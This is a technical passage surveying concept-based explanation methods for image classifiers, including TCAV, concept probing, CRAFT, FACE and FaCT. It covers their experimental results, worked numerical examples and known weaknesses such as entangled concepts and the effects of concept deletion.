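Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In many of these tests, the negative images showed rival concepts, such as dots, so that the CAV for stripes captured what distinguishes them from other textures. Stripes were the most important texture for "zebra" in every layer that passed the significance test. In one GoogLeNet layer, "dotted" also had a high score for zebras, but it failed the test. Red was important for fire engines, and arms were important for dumbbells. The dumbbell result needed only 30 images per concept. A "female" concept was also highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had intended to teach the network that association.

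Most of these results are what people would guess, so they show mainly that TCAV's explanations are plausible. A more informative experiment used networks for which the right answer was roughly known. Kim and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They trained four networks, each on a different version of these images. In one version every caption was correct, and in the others a random word such as "rabbit" replaced some of the captions. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both.

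To find out which, they tested the networks on photographs without captions. For cabs, accuracy suggested that all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV scored the picture above the caption in each. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption. As captions became less reliable, accuracy on cucumber photographs without captions rose, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. In a companion test, 50 people looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

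This is good evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses. But a caption and a cucumber look almost nothing alike and occupy different parts of the image, so they are much easier to tell apart than a yellow belly and a yellow breast.

TCAV can still suggest causes for a network's known errors. One network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. TCAV gave a type of aneurysm a fairly high score for grade 1, although doctors associate it with a higher grade.

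### Probes as a source of justifications

TCAV trains a probe only to obtain its direction, whereas concept probing, a separate line of work, treats the probe's predictions as the result. If a probe can tell from a layer's activations whether a bird has a yellow belly, researchers take this as evidence that the network has learned something about yellow bellies. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) uses this reasoning, then traces the concepts back to training images. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can only find concepts that someone has already thought of and labelled.

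de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, used probes to justify a network's answers with logic. They worked with synthetic drawings of trains, and trained three convolutional networks to recognise three types of train, with about 99% accuracy each. An ontology, here a set of logical definitions, described the types. For example, a passenger car is a wagon with a circle inside, and a long freight train belongs to type B.

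Their probes, called mapping networks, are small neural networks that each predict one concept from the classifier's activations. Unlike a CAV, a mapping network can combine activations non-linearly. For each drawing, the mapping networks predict which concepts are present, and a reasoning program searches for a minimal set of these observations and definitions from which the classifier's answer follows. In one case, the classifier labeled a drawing "type B", and the mapping networks detected a long train and a freight train but not a passenger train. The justification was that the train is long and carries freight, that such a train is a long freight train, and that long freight trains are type B.

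De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite sought justifications for 1,000 drawings for each of three networks. For 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of the drawings, respectively, every justification found used only correctly detected concepts. "Correctly" here means that the probes described the drawing accurately and the conclusion followed from the definitions. They acknowledge that the classifier could have reached its answer differently, and describe the justifications as plausible accounts of how it might have done so.

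Their other results tie the justifications somewhat more closely to what the network computes. They probed each classifier for 11 concepts, and the probes usually did best on concepts relevant to that classifier's task. No probe could detect "Has an open-roofed car", which was irrelevant to all three classifiers. They also developed a search procedure that discards activations a probe does not need. On average, it kept 5% of about 10,500 activations with similar accuracy, and four activations were enough to detect a "war train" with 99.3% accuracy.

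The one exception was the type C classifier, which encoded "long train" although length is not relevant to type C under the ontology. Most type C trains in the dataset happened to be long, so the network may have learned to use length as a shortcut. It may instead have retained information about length without using it, and the probe's accuracy cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

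### Which layer, and how much data

A probe's accuracy depends on the layer it is applied to. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could detect colours in every layer of a network, while objects and people became easier to detect in later layers. *Concept Probing* (2025), by de Sousa Ribeiro, Afonso Leote and Leite, proposes choosing the layer automatically, based on how informative and regular its activations are with respect to the concept.

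The layer where a concept is easiest to detect may not be the layer that computes it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes this point about language models, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, so later layers retain what earlier ones computed. It selects the layer where the probe's average score for positive examples rises most steeply, rather than the one with the highest accuracy. Many image classifiers, including the ResNet family, have similar additive connections, so they probably have the same problem.

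Most of the effort in probing goes into labelling images. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) tested five kinds of probe on eight image classifiers to measure how many images a probe needs. With 250 training images, the probes reached on average 97.3% of their best performance. Using images on which the classifier had been trained made no significant difference, so these can be reused when other images are scarce. Larger versions of the same classifier were slightly easier to probe, despite having more activations.

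Label errors did more harm. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduced probe accuracy by 9.3% in relative terms. For CUB, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled images for 11 attributes, including yellow belly and red eye, and found 18.2% of the original labels wrong. Of these errors, 93.4% marked an absent attribute as present. Training on the original labels reduced accuracy by 13.1%, more than random errors at a similar rate. A probe can learn errors that follow a pattern instead of partly averaging them out, as it can with random errors.

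### Readable, used or merely correlated

Probe accuracy alone cannot show that a concept matters to a class, because a network can hold information that it never uses. TCAV is less prone to this error because it measures the concept direction's effect on the class logit.

TCAV does not guard against a probe that has learned the wrong concept. The training images define the concept, and the probe will use any feature that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. If the horses in those images usually stand in fields, a probe for "horse" can score well by detecting grass, and its CAV will point partly towards grass.

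Because Koh and colleagues' bird attribute labels are species-wide, a probe can get "yellow belly" right by identifying which species have one, without using the belly's appearance. Even with this help, the linear probes they trained on their ordinary bird classifier made about three times as many errors as their bottleneck models. The probes also did worse on knee X-rays, where their typical error in grading features such as bone spurs was 0.68, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues concluded that linear combinations of an ordinary network's activations do not predict these concepts accurately, which makes it difficult to explain the network in terms of them afterwards. A non-linear probe might recover more, but a more powerful probe can also compute more of the concept itself instead of reading it from the network's activations.

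In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a probe can perform using only correlated features. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object from Broden, the dataset used in Network Dissection. For each object, they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 more images without the object that the probe wrongly classified as containing it. A probe for "car", for example, might misclassify empty streets. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negative images.

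The second probe was trained without labelled examples of the object, yet it detected the object in new images with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard probe. Guessing gives 50%, so context alone accounted for 24 of the standard probe's 31 points above chance. The two CAVs also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). By comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", different objects that share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

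Some overlap is inevitable because the second probe was trained on images chosen by the standard probe, and some of the false alarms may have contained an object that the annotators missed. The main finding, that high accuracy is possible without the concept, still holds. The standard probe could also easily have gone wrong, because a layer has far more activations than the 100 training images. Many boundaries therefore separate those images perfectly, and most of them need not follow the object.

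### Measuring alignment, and improving it

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of alignment, meaning how well a CAV captures its intended concept. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after random backgrounds have replaced the original ones. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness is high if changes that leave the object in place, such as mirroring the image, barely move the activations along the CAV:

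*R* = 1 − average of |*v* · Δ*z*| / ‖Δ*z*‖

where Δ*z* is the change in the activations. If the change is entirely along the CAV, *R* is 0, and if it is at right angles to the CAV, *R* is 1.

They used these measures to compare several ways of training a CAV. One uses object outlines, much as Net2Vec does. Another, pooling, gives each unit the same weight at every position, so the probe cannot learn that a feature matters in only one corner.

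| How the CAV was obtained | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference between average activations | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Linear probe with pooling | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outlines with pooling | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of the two pooled CAVs | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

With random backgrounds, the standard probe was only about five points better than guessing. Part of the fall may be an artefact, since a horse pasted into a kitchen is unlike anything in the network's training data. The outline method also has an unfair advantage on the segmentation score, because it is trained to optimise what that score measures. Hard accuracy is the better comparison, and the best method reached only 60.7% on it.

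Pooling needs no extra labels and improved both hard accuracy and the segmentation score for the standard probe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also suggest training on negative images that resemble the concept's usual setting, and subtracting the false-alarm direction from a CAV. When they did this for "car", the roads and vegetation became much fainter in a synthetic image of what the CAV responds to.

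Their results also suggest that CAVs have some value. They computed TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For every type of CAV, moving towards "dog" raised the score of a typical dog breed about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. Several late layers showed no such difference, even though linear probes usually do well there. "Dog" is also an easy case, since a CAV that partly encodes lawns and leads could still favour dogs over teapots but might not separate two breeds.

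### Layers, tangles and positions

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) identifies three ways a TCAV score can mislead even when the probe is accurate. The researchers built a synthetic dataset, Elements, whose images contain several small shapes with controlled colours, textures and positions. Because they decide which properties define a class, they know which concepts an accurate network should use.

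One problem is that TCAV's result can depend on the layer. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones. Nicolson and colleagues proved that two CAVs from different layers can have exactly the same effect only if the computation between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at steps of exactly the earlier layer's CAV. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, so each layer's CAV in effect tests a different version of the concept.

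One score measures how much the layers agree. It is 1 when all layers fall on the same side of the chance level, 0 when they split evenly, and 0.5 when four layers split three to one. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and 6 classes in ImageNet. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, a disagreement that testing only one layer would not reveal.

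Concepts can also become entangled, so that a CAV for one partly represents another. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colours and shapes were independent; in the second, only triangles could be red; in the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar as the association grew stronger, and in the third version they pointed in almost the same direction. CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts tended to point in opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

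This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". When colours and shapes were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" scored highly across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored highly too. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading, since the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing a striped triangle, whatever the colour, and so probably did not use red. They may be wrong, because every red shape in this dataset is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence of a triangle without ever missing a striped one. Showing the network striped red squares would settle whether it uses red. If it mistook them for triangles, the high score for "red" would be correct.

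Finally, a CAV can depend on position. When every striped example had its stripes on the left, the resulting CAV gave most weight to activations on the left, so it represented "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues show this by mapping the size of the CAV's weights at each position. They also used position-dependent CAVs to show, correctly, that a network took position into account. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ from chance.

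They recommend testing several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and inspecting the position maps. A skin cancer classifier shows why these checks matter. Its TCAV scores looked convincing because irregular features of a mole, which dermatologists associate with melanoma, scored highly for malignancy, and many of the medical scores agreed across layers. But probes trained against random images detected the medical concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy. Using images without the feature as negatives raised this to between 60% and 75%, but it also made the CAV for "regular vascular structures" more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, apparently because both had the same negative images. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs gave meaningful scores. The choice of negative images had changed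 what the CAVs represented. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, treat the choice of concept dataset as a general problem, which a later section discusses.

### Reading and writing directions

Even a probe that detects exactly the right concept can give TCAV the wrong direction. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish the direction in which a network writes a concept into its activations from the direction that is best for reading it out. They start from a simple model of the activations at one position:

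*x* = α*s* + β*d*

Here *s* is the concept's writing direction and α is how strongly the concept is present. The term β*d* is a distractor, something unrelated that affects the same units. To recover α, a probe needs a reading direction *w* that ignores the distractor (*w* · *d* = 0) and responds to the concept (*w* · *s* = 1). *w* and *s* point in different directions unless the distractor is at right angles to the concept.

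Suppose that red plumage raises only unit A, so *s* = (1, 0), while bright light raises units A and B equally, so *d* = (1, 1). A bird with redness 2 in light of strength 3 gives the activations (5, 3). Unit A's activation is the sum of redness and light. The reading direction (1, −1) subtracts the light and gives 5 − 3 = 2, the correct redness. It has a negative weight for unit B, even though redness has no effect on that unit.

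Now suppose the score for some forest species depends only on darkness, so its logit is −B and its gradient is (0, −1). Making the bird redder changes only unit A, so it does not affect the logit. But TCAV uses the reading direction, and (0, −1) · (1, −1) = 1, which is positive for every image. The TCAV score for "red" is therefore 1, whereas the writing direction gives the correct score of 0.

The writing direction can be estimated from how the activations vary with the probe's output *z* = *w* · *x*:

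*ŝ* = cov[*x*, *z*] / var[*z*]

When the labels are "present" and "absent", a related estimate is the average activation of images with the concept minus the average of images without it. This is the "difference between average activations" in the table above, where it had the lowest hard accuracy. The estimate corrects for the way a probe cancels out unrelated features, but it relies on the model's assumption that distractors are unrelated to the concept. If red birds are usually photographed in bright light, for example, the difference will also include the light.

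Doumanoglou and colleagues use the reading direction to show where in an image a concept is present, and the writing direction to show how the output responds when there is more of it. Together, the two directions give a map of how much the concept contributes to a class at each position. The method learns the directions in pairs without concept labels, by grouping similar activations, and names them afterwards with Network Dissection. In experiments on synthetic data with known directions, it recovered the correct pairs. The true directions are unknown for real networks, so the researchers judged those pairs by how interpretable they were and how strongly they influenced the output.

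## CRAFT: finding concepts without labels and testing them by deletion

TCAV can only test concepts that an investigator has already thought of. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) describe an ImageNet classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". Their method traced this label to two concepts, which they interpreted as dirt and ski trousers. Both often appear in ImageNet's shovel photographs, where people are clearing snow. An investigator using TCAV to test "shovel" would probably not have thought to collect pictures of ski trousers.

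The best-known earlier method for finding concepts automatically was ACE, which Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019. ACE cuts photographs of a class into segments, enlarges each segment to the network's input size and fills the space around it with a plain colour. It then groups segments with similar activations, discards groups that look like outliers, and scores the rest with TCAV. Each segment can belong to only one group, and ACE does not measure how much information the discarded groups held. The fill can also change the prediction, because many fill colours are not neutral to a network, as Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues note in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*.

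### Factorising the activations

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) uses square crops instead of segments. Many modern networks are trained on crops, so the crops need no filling. CRAFT also lets a crop contain several concepts in different amounts.

1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong. Leaving out the errors would hide the concepts that cause them.
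2. Cut crops from the images, enlarge them, and record the pooled activations of a chosen layer. With *n* crops and *p* units, this gives a table *A* with *n* rows and *p* columns. The method needs a layer whose activations are never negative, which is true of most convolutional layers.
3. Choose a number of concepts *r*, often 25, and find two smaller tables without negative entries whose product is as close as possible to *A*:

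(*U*, *W*) = argmin ½ ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², with *U* ≥ 0 and *W* ≥ 0

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This step is called non-negative matrix factorisation. Each column of *W* is a concept, a direction in activation space much like a CAV. Each row of *U* lists how much of each concept a crop contains. To explain a new image, the investigator keeps *W* fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each concept that best rebuild the image's activations.

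For example, suppose a layer has three units and the two concepts are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) then contains two parts of the first concept and one part of the second. The middle unit belongs to both concepts, so it would be hard to label on its own. Because no amount can be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out. Researchers have found that this tends to produce concepts people can recognise.

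The investigator still has to name each concept by looking at the crops where it is strongest. For "chain saw", the main concepts appeared to be only two parts of the saw, the engine and the blade, along with a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) also point out in *TraNCE* that the factorisation starts from random values, so it can produce different concepts on each run.

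### Splitting, ranking and locating concepts

Late layers tend to merge things that earlier layers keep apart, so the crops for one concept can look unrelated. When this happens, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, and the investigator can repeat the step.

To rank concepts by importance, Fel and colleagues avoid TCAV's derivatives, which become noisier the further a layer is from the output. Instead, they multiply the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuild the activations, and run the rest of the network. They repeat this many times and calculate how much of the variation in the output *Y* involves each concept. This is the concept's total Sobol index, a measure borrowed from sensitivity analysis:

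*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all masks except *M*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every mask except concept *i*'s is held fixed. Suppose two concepts contribute 2 and 3 to a logit and do not interact. Variance grows with the square of the contribution, so their indices are 4/13 and 9/13, or 0.31 and 0.69. If the second concept lowered the logit by 3, its index would still be 0.69. A high index therefore means that the output is sensitive to the concept, whether the concept raises or lowers it.

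Finally, CRAFT draws a heatmap for each concept by applying an ordinary heatmap method to the amount of the concept instead of the class score. Many such methods require the derivative of this amount with respect to the activations. CRAFT finds the amounts by numerical search, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. Fel and colleagues instead calculate the derivative from the conditions that the search's solution must satisfy.

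The later thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes methods of this kind as doing two separate jobs: learning a dictionary of directions and estimating how much each direction matters. An explanation may rank its concepts correctly even though the concepts themselves are poor, or it may find good concepts and rank them badly.

### Can people use the concepts?

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images. One task used a husky-or-wolf classifier with a bias for participants to discover. Another used a classifier of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and the third used a classifier that confuses two kinds of fox. The table gives participants' average accuracy over three sessions.

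| Explanation shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT without its heatmaps | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT was clearly the most helpful for huskies and wolves. For leaves, the best heatmap method was only about a point behind CRAFT. For foxes, people did worse with any of the concept-based explanations than with none.

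This gives better evidence than asking people whether an explanation makes sense, because a convincing but false explanation should not help them predict the classifier's answers. A false explanation can still help if the false concept usually appears alongside the true one, as the red shoulders and reeds did in the blackbird example.

In a separate study, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other volunteers tested the splitting step. They had to find which of five crops came from a different concept. Non-experts found it 61.1% of the time for the original concepts and 67.0% for the sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70.2% to 74.8%, but this difference was not statistically significant. When shown a single crop, both groups chose the sub-concept over its parent as the better match about 75% of the time. This result is weaker evidence because every crop came from the sub-concept, and a narrower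 group would resemble its own members more closely.

### Completeness

A list of concepts can be accurate and still omit most of what a network uses. Completeness is how much of the network's performance can be recovered from the concepts alone. Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure of it in 2020. They train a decoder to turn concept scores back into activations, pass these through the network's remaining layers, and compare the resulting accuracy with the network's normal accuracy:

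completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

Suppose a classifier of 200 bird species is 82.5% accurate, and 62% accurate when it has only the concepts. Subtracting the chance accuracy of 0.5% from both figures gives a completeness of 61.5/82, or 0.75. Yeh and colleagues also developed a way to divide this completeness score among the concepts.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) instead defines completeness as how closely any function of the concept scores could reproduce the network's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. This definition is better suited to explaining a network, because an explanation should account for the network's mistakes too.

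### Deleting and inserting concepts

Completeness describes a whole set of concepts, while concept deletion tests whether an explanation ranks them correctly. The investigator removes concepts from the activations one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and measures the network's performance after each step. If the ranking is right, performance should fall quickly.

Suppose a network recognises cardinals using four concepts: snow, red plumage, crest and black face. Explanation A ranks them in that order, and explanation B ranks them in reverse. The accuracies in this example are invented.

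| Concepts removed | Accuracy, A's order | Accuracy, B's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 95% |
| 2 | 20% | 85% |
| 3 | 10% | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

The investigator summarises each curve by joining its points with straight lines and calculating the area underneath. For A, the four strips have average heights of 70%, 30%, 15% and 5%, so the area is 0.30. For B, it is 0.725. A has the better ranking, although a birdwatcher would find B more plausible.

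Concept insertion starts with every concept removed and restores them from most to least important, so a good ranking makes performance rise quickly. Under A's order, accuracy goes from 0% to 60%, 85%, 95% and 100%, so the area under the curve is 0.725.

Fel and colleagues report the deletion curve itself, so lower is better, while other papers report the area above it, so higher is better. The area above the curve is 0.70 for A and 0.275 for B.

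Fel and colleagues ranked concepts by Sobol index and by TCAV score on more than 100,000 images, and the Sobol ranking gave steeper deletion and insertion curves. Both rankings used the same concepts, so the result is evidence that Sobol indices measure importance better than TCAV scores, but it provides little evidence about whether CRAFT found the right concepts.

### Activations the network never meets

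The main objection to deletion is that it produces activations that no photograph would. Removing "red plumage" from a cardinal's activations leaves those of a bird with colourless plumage, rather than those of a brown cardinal. The later layers were never trained on such input, so accuracy might fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the network relied on red. The objection applies even more strongly to insertion, which starts from blank activations. ACE's filled-in segments cause much the same problem in the image itself.

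One reply is that deletion compares rankings. If two rankings cover the same concepts and deleting in one order causes a much faster fall, the strangeness of the altered inputs is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It could still explain part of it, because removing a concept that makes up much of the activation distorts the input more than removing a minor one, regardless of how the network uses them.

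The strength of the objection also depends on the layer. If only a weighted sum separates the layer from the logits, as in the toy network in the first section, each concept adds a fixed amount to each logit. Removing the concept subtracts exactly that amount, and no later computation can produce an unexpected effect. But the test also becomes easier to pass, because ranking concepts by their contribution to a logit automatically gives the steepest fall in that logit. The objection is strongest in early layers, where much non-linear computation remains.

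How often a concept is absent also matters. An amount of zero is common for "crest", because a network regularly processes images without crests, but it is unusual for a concept present in every image.

An investigator can avoid the problem by changing the image instead, for example by removing a bird's beak from a computer-generated scene. With photographs, Grobrügge and colleagues hide regions without filling them in. They pass a mask through the network along with the image, so that each layer after the first ignores activations that come only from the hidden region. They acknowledge that the mask's outline can still reveal the object's shape.

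### Preserving the network's predictions

Another weakness of deletion is that it starts from the rebuilt activations *UW*ᵀ rather than the original ones, and the network may respond to these differently even before any concept is deleted. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) used CRAFT to rebuild the activations of images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. The network then classified only 40% of the "train" images correctly.

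This happens because factorisation is fitted to preserve the activations, whether or not the classifier uses them. Suppose two units have activations (10, 1), and the logit is 0.1 times the first plus 5 times the second. Reconstructing the activations as (10, 0) introduces an error of only 1 but lowers the logit from 6 to 1. Reconstructing them as (7, 1) introduces an error of 3 but lowers the logit only to 5.7.

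FACE therefore adds a penalty for changing the predictions:

½ ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖² + λ · KL(*h*(*A*) ‖ *h*(*UW*ᵀ))

Here *h* is the rest of the network and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how much the class probabilities change when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones, and is 0 if they don't change.

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT and with ICE, a 2021 method that factorises whole activation maps instead of crops. They used 25 concepts per class and ranked them by Sobol index. The table shows results for ResNet-34 on 10,000 correctly classified images from ten ImageNet classes. Higher scores are better for both insertion and deletion.

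| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

FACE reconstructs the activations least accurately but preserves the predictions best. Its lead in deletion was larger on a smaller network, MobileNetV2, where it scored 0.882 against CRAFT's 0.646. The lead was small on photographs of faces with only four classes, where FACE scored 0.635 against CRAFT's 0.604 using ResNet-34. The penalty needs tuning, because a very large λ reduced both deletion scores and accuracy on ImageNet.

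Bhusal and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence limits how much the predictions can change. The absolute changes in the class probabilities sum to at most √(2 · KL). For the average divergence of 0.220, that limit is 0.66 out of a maximum of 2, so the guarantee is fairly loose. It also covers only fidelity, not faithfulness.

For the class "grey hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, ICE highlighted the forehead, and FACE highlighted other facial features. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network relies on the face. They may be right, since both the face and hair show age, but recolouring the hair in the photographs would test this more directly. They did not study whether people can understand FACE's concepts.

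Akpudo and colleagues replaced CRAFT's factorisation with a small neural network that compresses and rebuilds the activations, because they argue that weighted sums cannot capture the subtle differences in fine-grained classification. They score explanations from their method, TraNCE, by averaging fidelity with "coherence", a signal-processing measure of how consistently two sets of predictions vary together. Both measures compare only predictions. On four ImageNet classes and two networks, TraNCE and CRAFT differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, and CRAFT was sometimes ahead. Coherence was above 99% for both methods in every case, so it hardly distinguishes them.

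### Building the concepts into the network

All these methods explain an approximation of the network. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the concepts part of the network, so there is nothing to approximate. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into a trained classifier and passes only the reconstructed activations to the later layers. The autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts for all ImageNet classes together. In the convolutional versions, at most 16 or 32 of them are active at each image position.

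The classifier is a B-cos network, a type designed so that its outputs can be divided exactly among its inputs. Each unit computes

output = (*w* · *x*) · |cos(*w*, *x*)|^(B−1)

where *w* has length 1, cos(*w*, *x*) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, and B is a fixed number greater than 1. For any one image, the cosine is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The same holds for a stack of such layers. Each logit is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of contributions from pixels. In one example, the concept "yellow" supplied 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

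Even an exact contribution can differ from the amount the logit would lose if the concept were removed. For example, suppose a single unit with B = 2 has weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4). The input points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Removing the second input, which contributed 3.2, leaves (3, 0). The weighted sum is now 1.8 and the cosine 0.6, so the output is 1.08. The output falls by 3.92 rather than 3.2 because the removal also weakens the unit's response to the first input.

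Deletion is therefore still an informative test for FaCT. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran it on 400 images from 50 classes, ranking the same concepts by contribution, by gradient and by Sobol index. Removing concepts in order of contribution made the top logit and accuracy fall fastest, especially in earlier layers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sobol indices. Because there were so many concepts, the researchers used only an eighth of CRAFT's usual sampling, and even that took over 32,000 runs of the network per image.

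In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after the removal of just a few concepts that were active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent an average activation needed to rebuild any image. The objection to deletion is strongest here, because the network had never processed an image without them. When the researchers protected these concepts from removal, the sudden collapse disappeared, but removing the others in order of contribution still lowered accuracy fastest. The size of a drop can thus be misleading even when the comparison between rankings is valid.

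FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than three percentage points below that of the original B-cos networks, which included a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. Because all classes share the same concepts, FaCT can also show why the network confuses two classes. When the network misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits.

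Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced the C²-score to measure whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in different images. They use DINOv2, a separate general-purpose vision network, to extract features from the image regions that activate a concept. The score is the average similarity of these features minus the similarity for randomly chosen regions. Without this subtraction, methods that find concepts within a single class would have an advantage, because random regions score about 0.40 within a class but almost 0 across the whole dataset.

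FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual units of a B-cos network. In a user study, 38 volunteers also rated FaCT's concepts as much easier to interpret than single units. Every participant's ratings correlated positively with the C²-score, and for 20 of them the correlation exceeded 0.7. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. That comparison focused on concepts rated 2.5 or lower without highlighting, so part of the rise may be chance, since unusually low scores tend to go up when someone else rates the same concept.

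On CUB, a ResNet-34 version lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and its C²-score in the last block was 0.58, up from 0.32 for single units. Many concepts in the middle layers matched bird parts such as heads, beaks and legs, while earlier layers had more concepts for branches, water and other backgrounds. Adding up the background concepts' contributions to each species would show how much the network relies on habitat.

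FaCT's exact sums apply only to the network that contains the autoencoder, not to an ordinary classifier already in use. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also acknowledge that faithful contributions do not make concepts interpretable, and volunteers gave some of the concepts low ratings.

### What a completeness guarantee covers

Johanna Vielhaben and colleagues had already achieved exact sums for ordinary networks in 2023 with multi-dimensional concept discovery. In this method, a concept is a set of several directions instead of one, so it can vary in more than strength. Whatever the concepts do not cover goes into a remainder. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder always add up to the logit, however poor the concepts are, so the size of the remainder is more informative than the exactness of the sum. In an example from Grobrügge and colleagues, who combined the method with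 better image segments, the concepts had a completeness of 0.66.

Kůr and colleagues work out what such guarantees imply in general. They treat each discovery method as an encoder, which turns activations into concept amounts, and a decoder, which turns the amounts back into activations. They then prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

The completeness error is the smallest difference from the network's outputs that any function of the concept amounts could achieve. The fidelity error is the difference from the network's original outputs when its later layers process the rebuilt activations. *L* is the largest factor by which those layers can magnify a change in their input. If the activations are rebuilt perfectly, all three errors are zero.

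The bounds were tested on a ResNet-50, using five discovery methods with 5 to 50 concepts. At the last hidden layer, the fidelity error was only about a quarter of its upper bound. Training new output layers on the concept amounts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so most of the missing information was probably absent from the concepts rather than badly decoded.

For the four methods with linear decoders, the concepts' contributions added up to the rebuilt logit with an error below 0.00002. But the rebuilt logit typically differed from the real one by about 6, so a near-exact sum does not show that the concepts explain the network's actual output. The gap would probably be smaller for CRAFT, which uses about 25 concepts for a single class, whereas these methods used at most 50 for all 1,000 classes.

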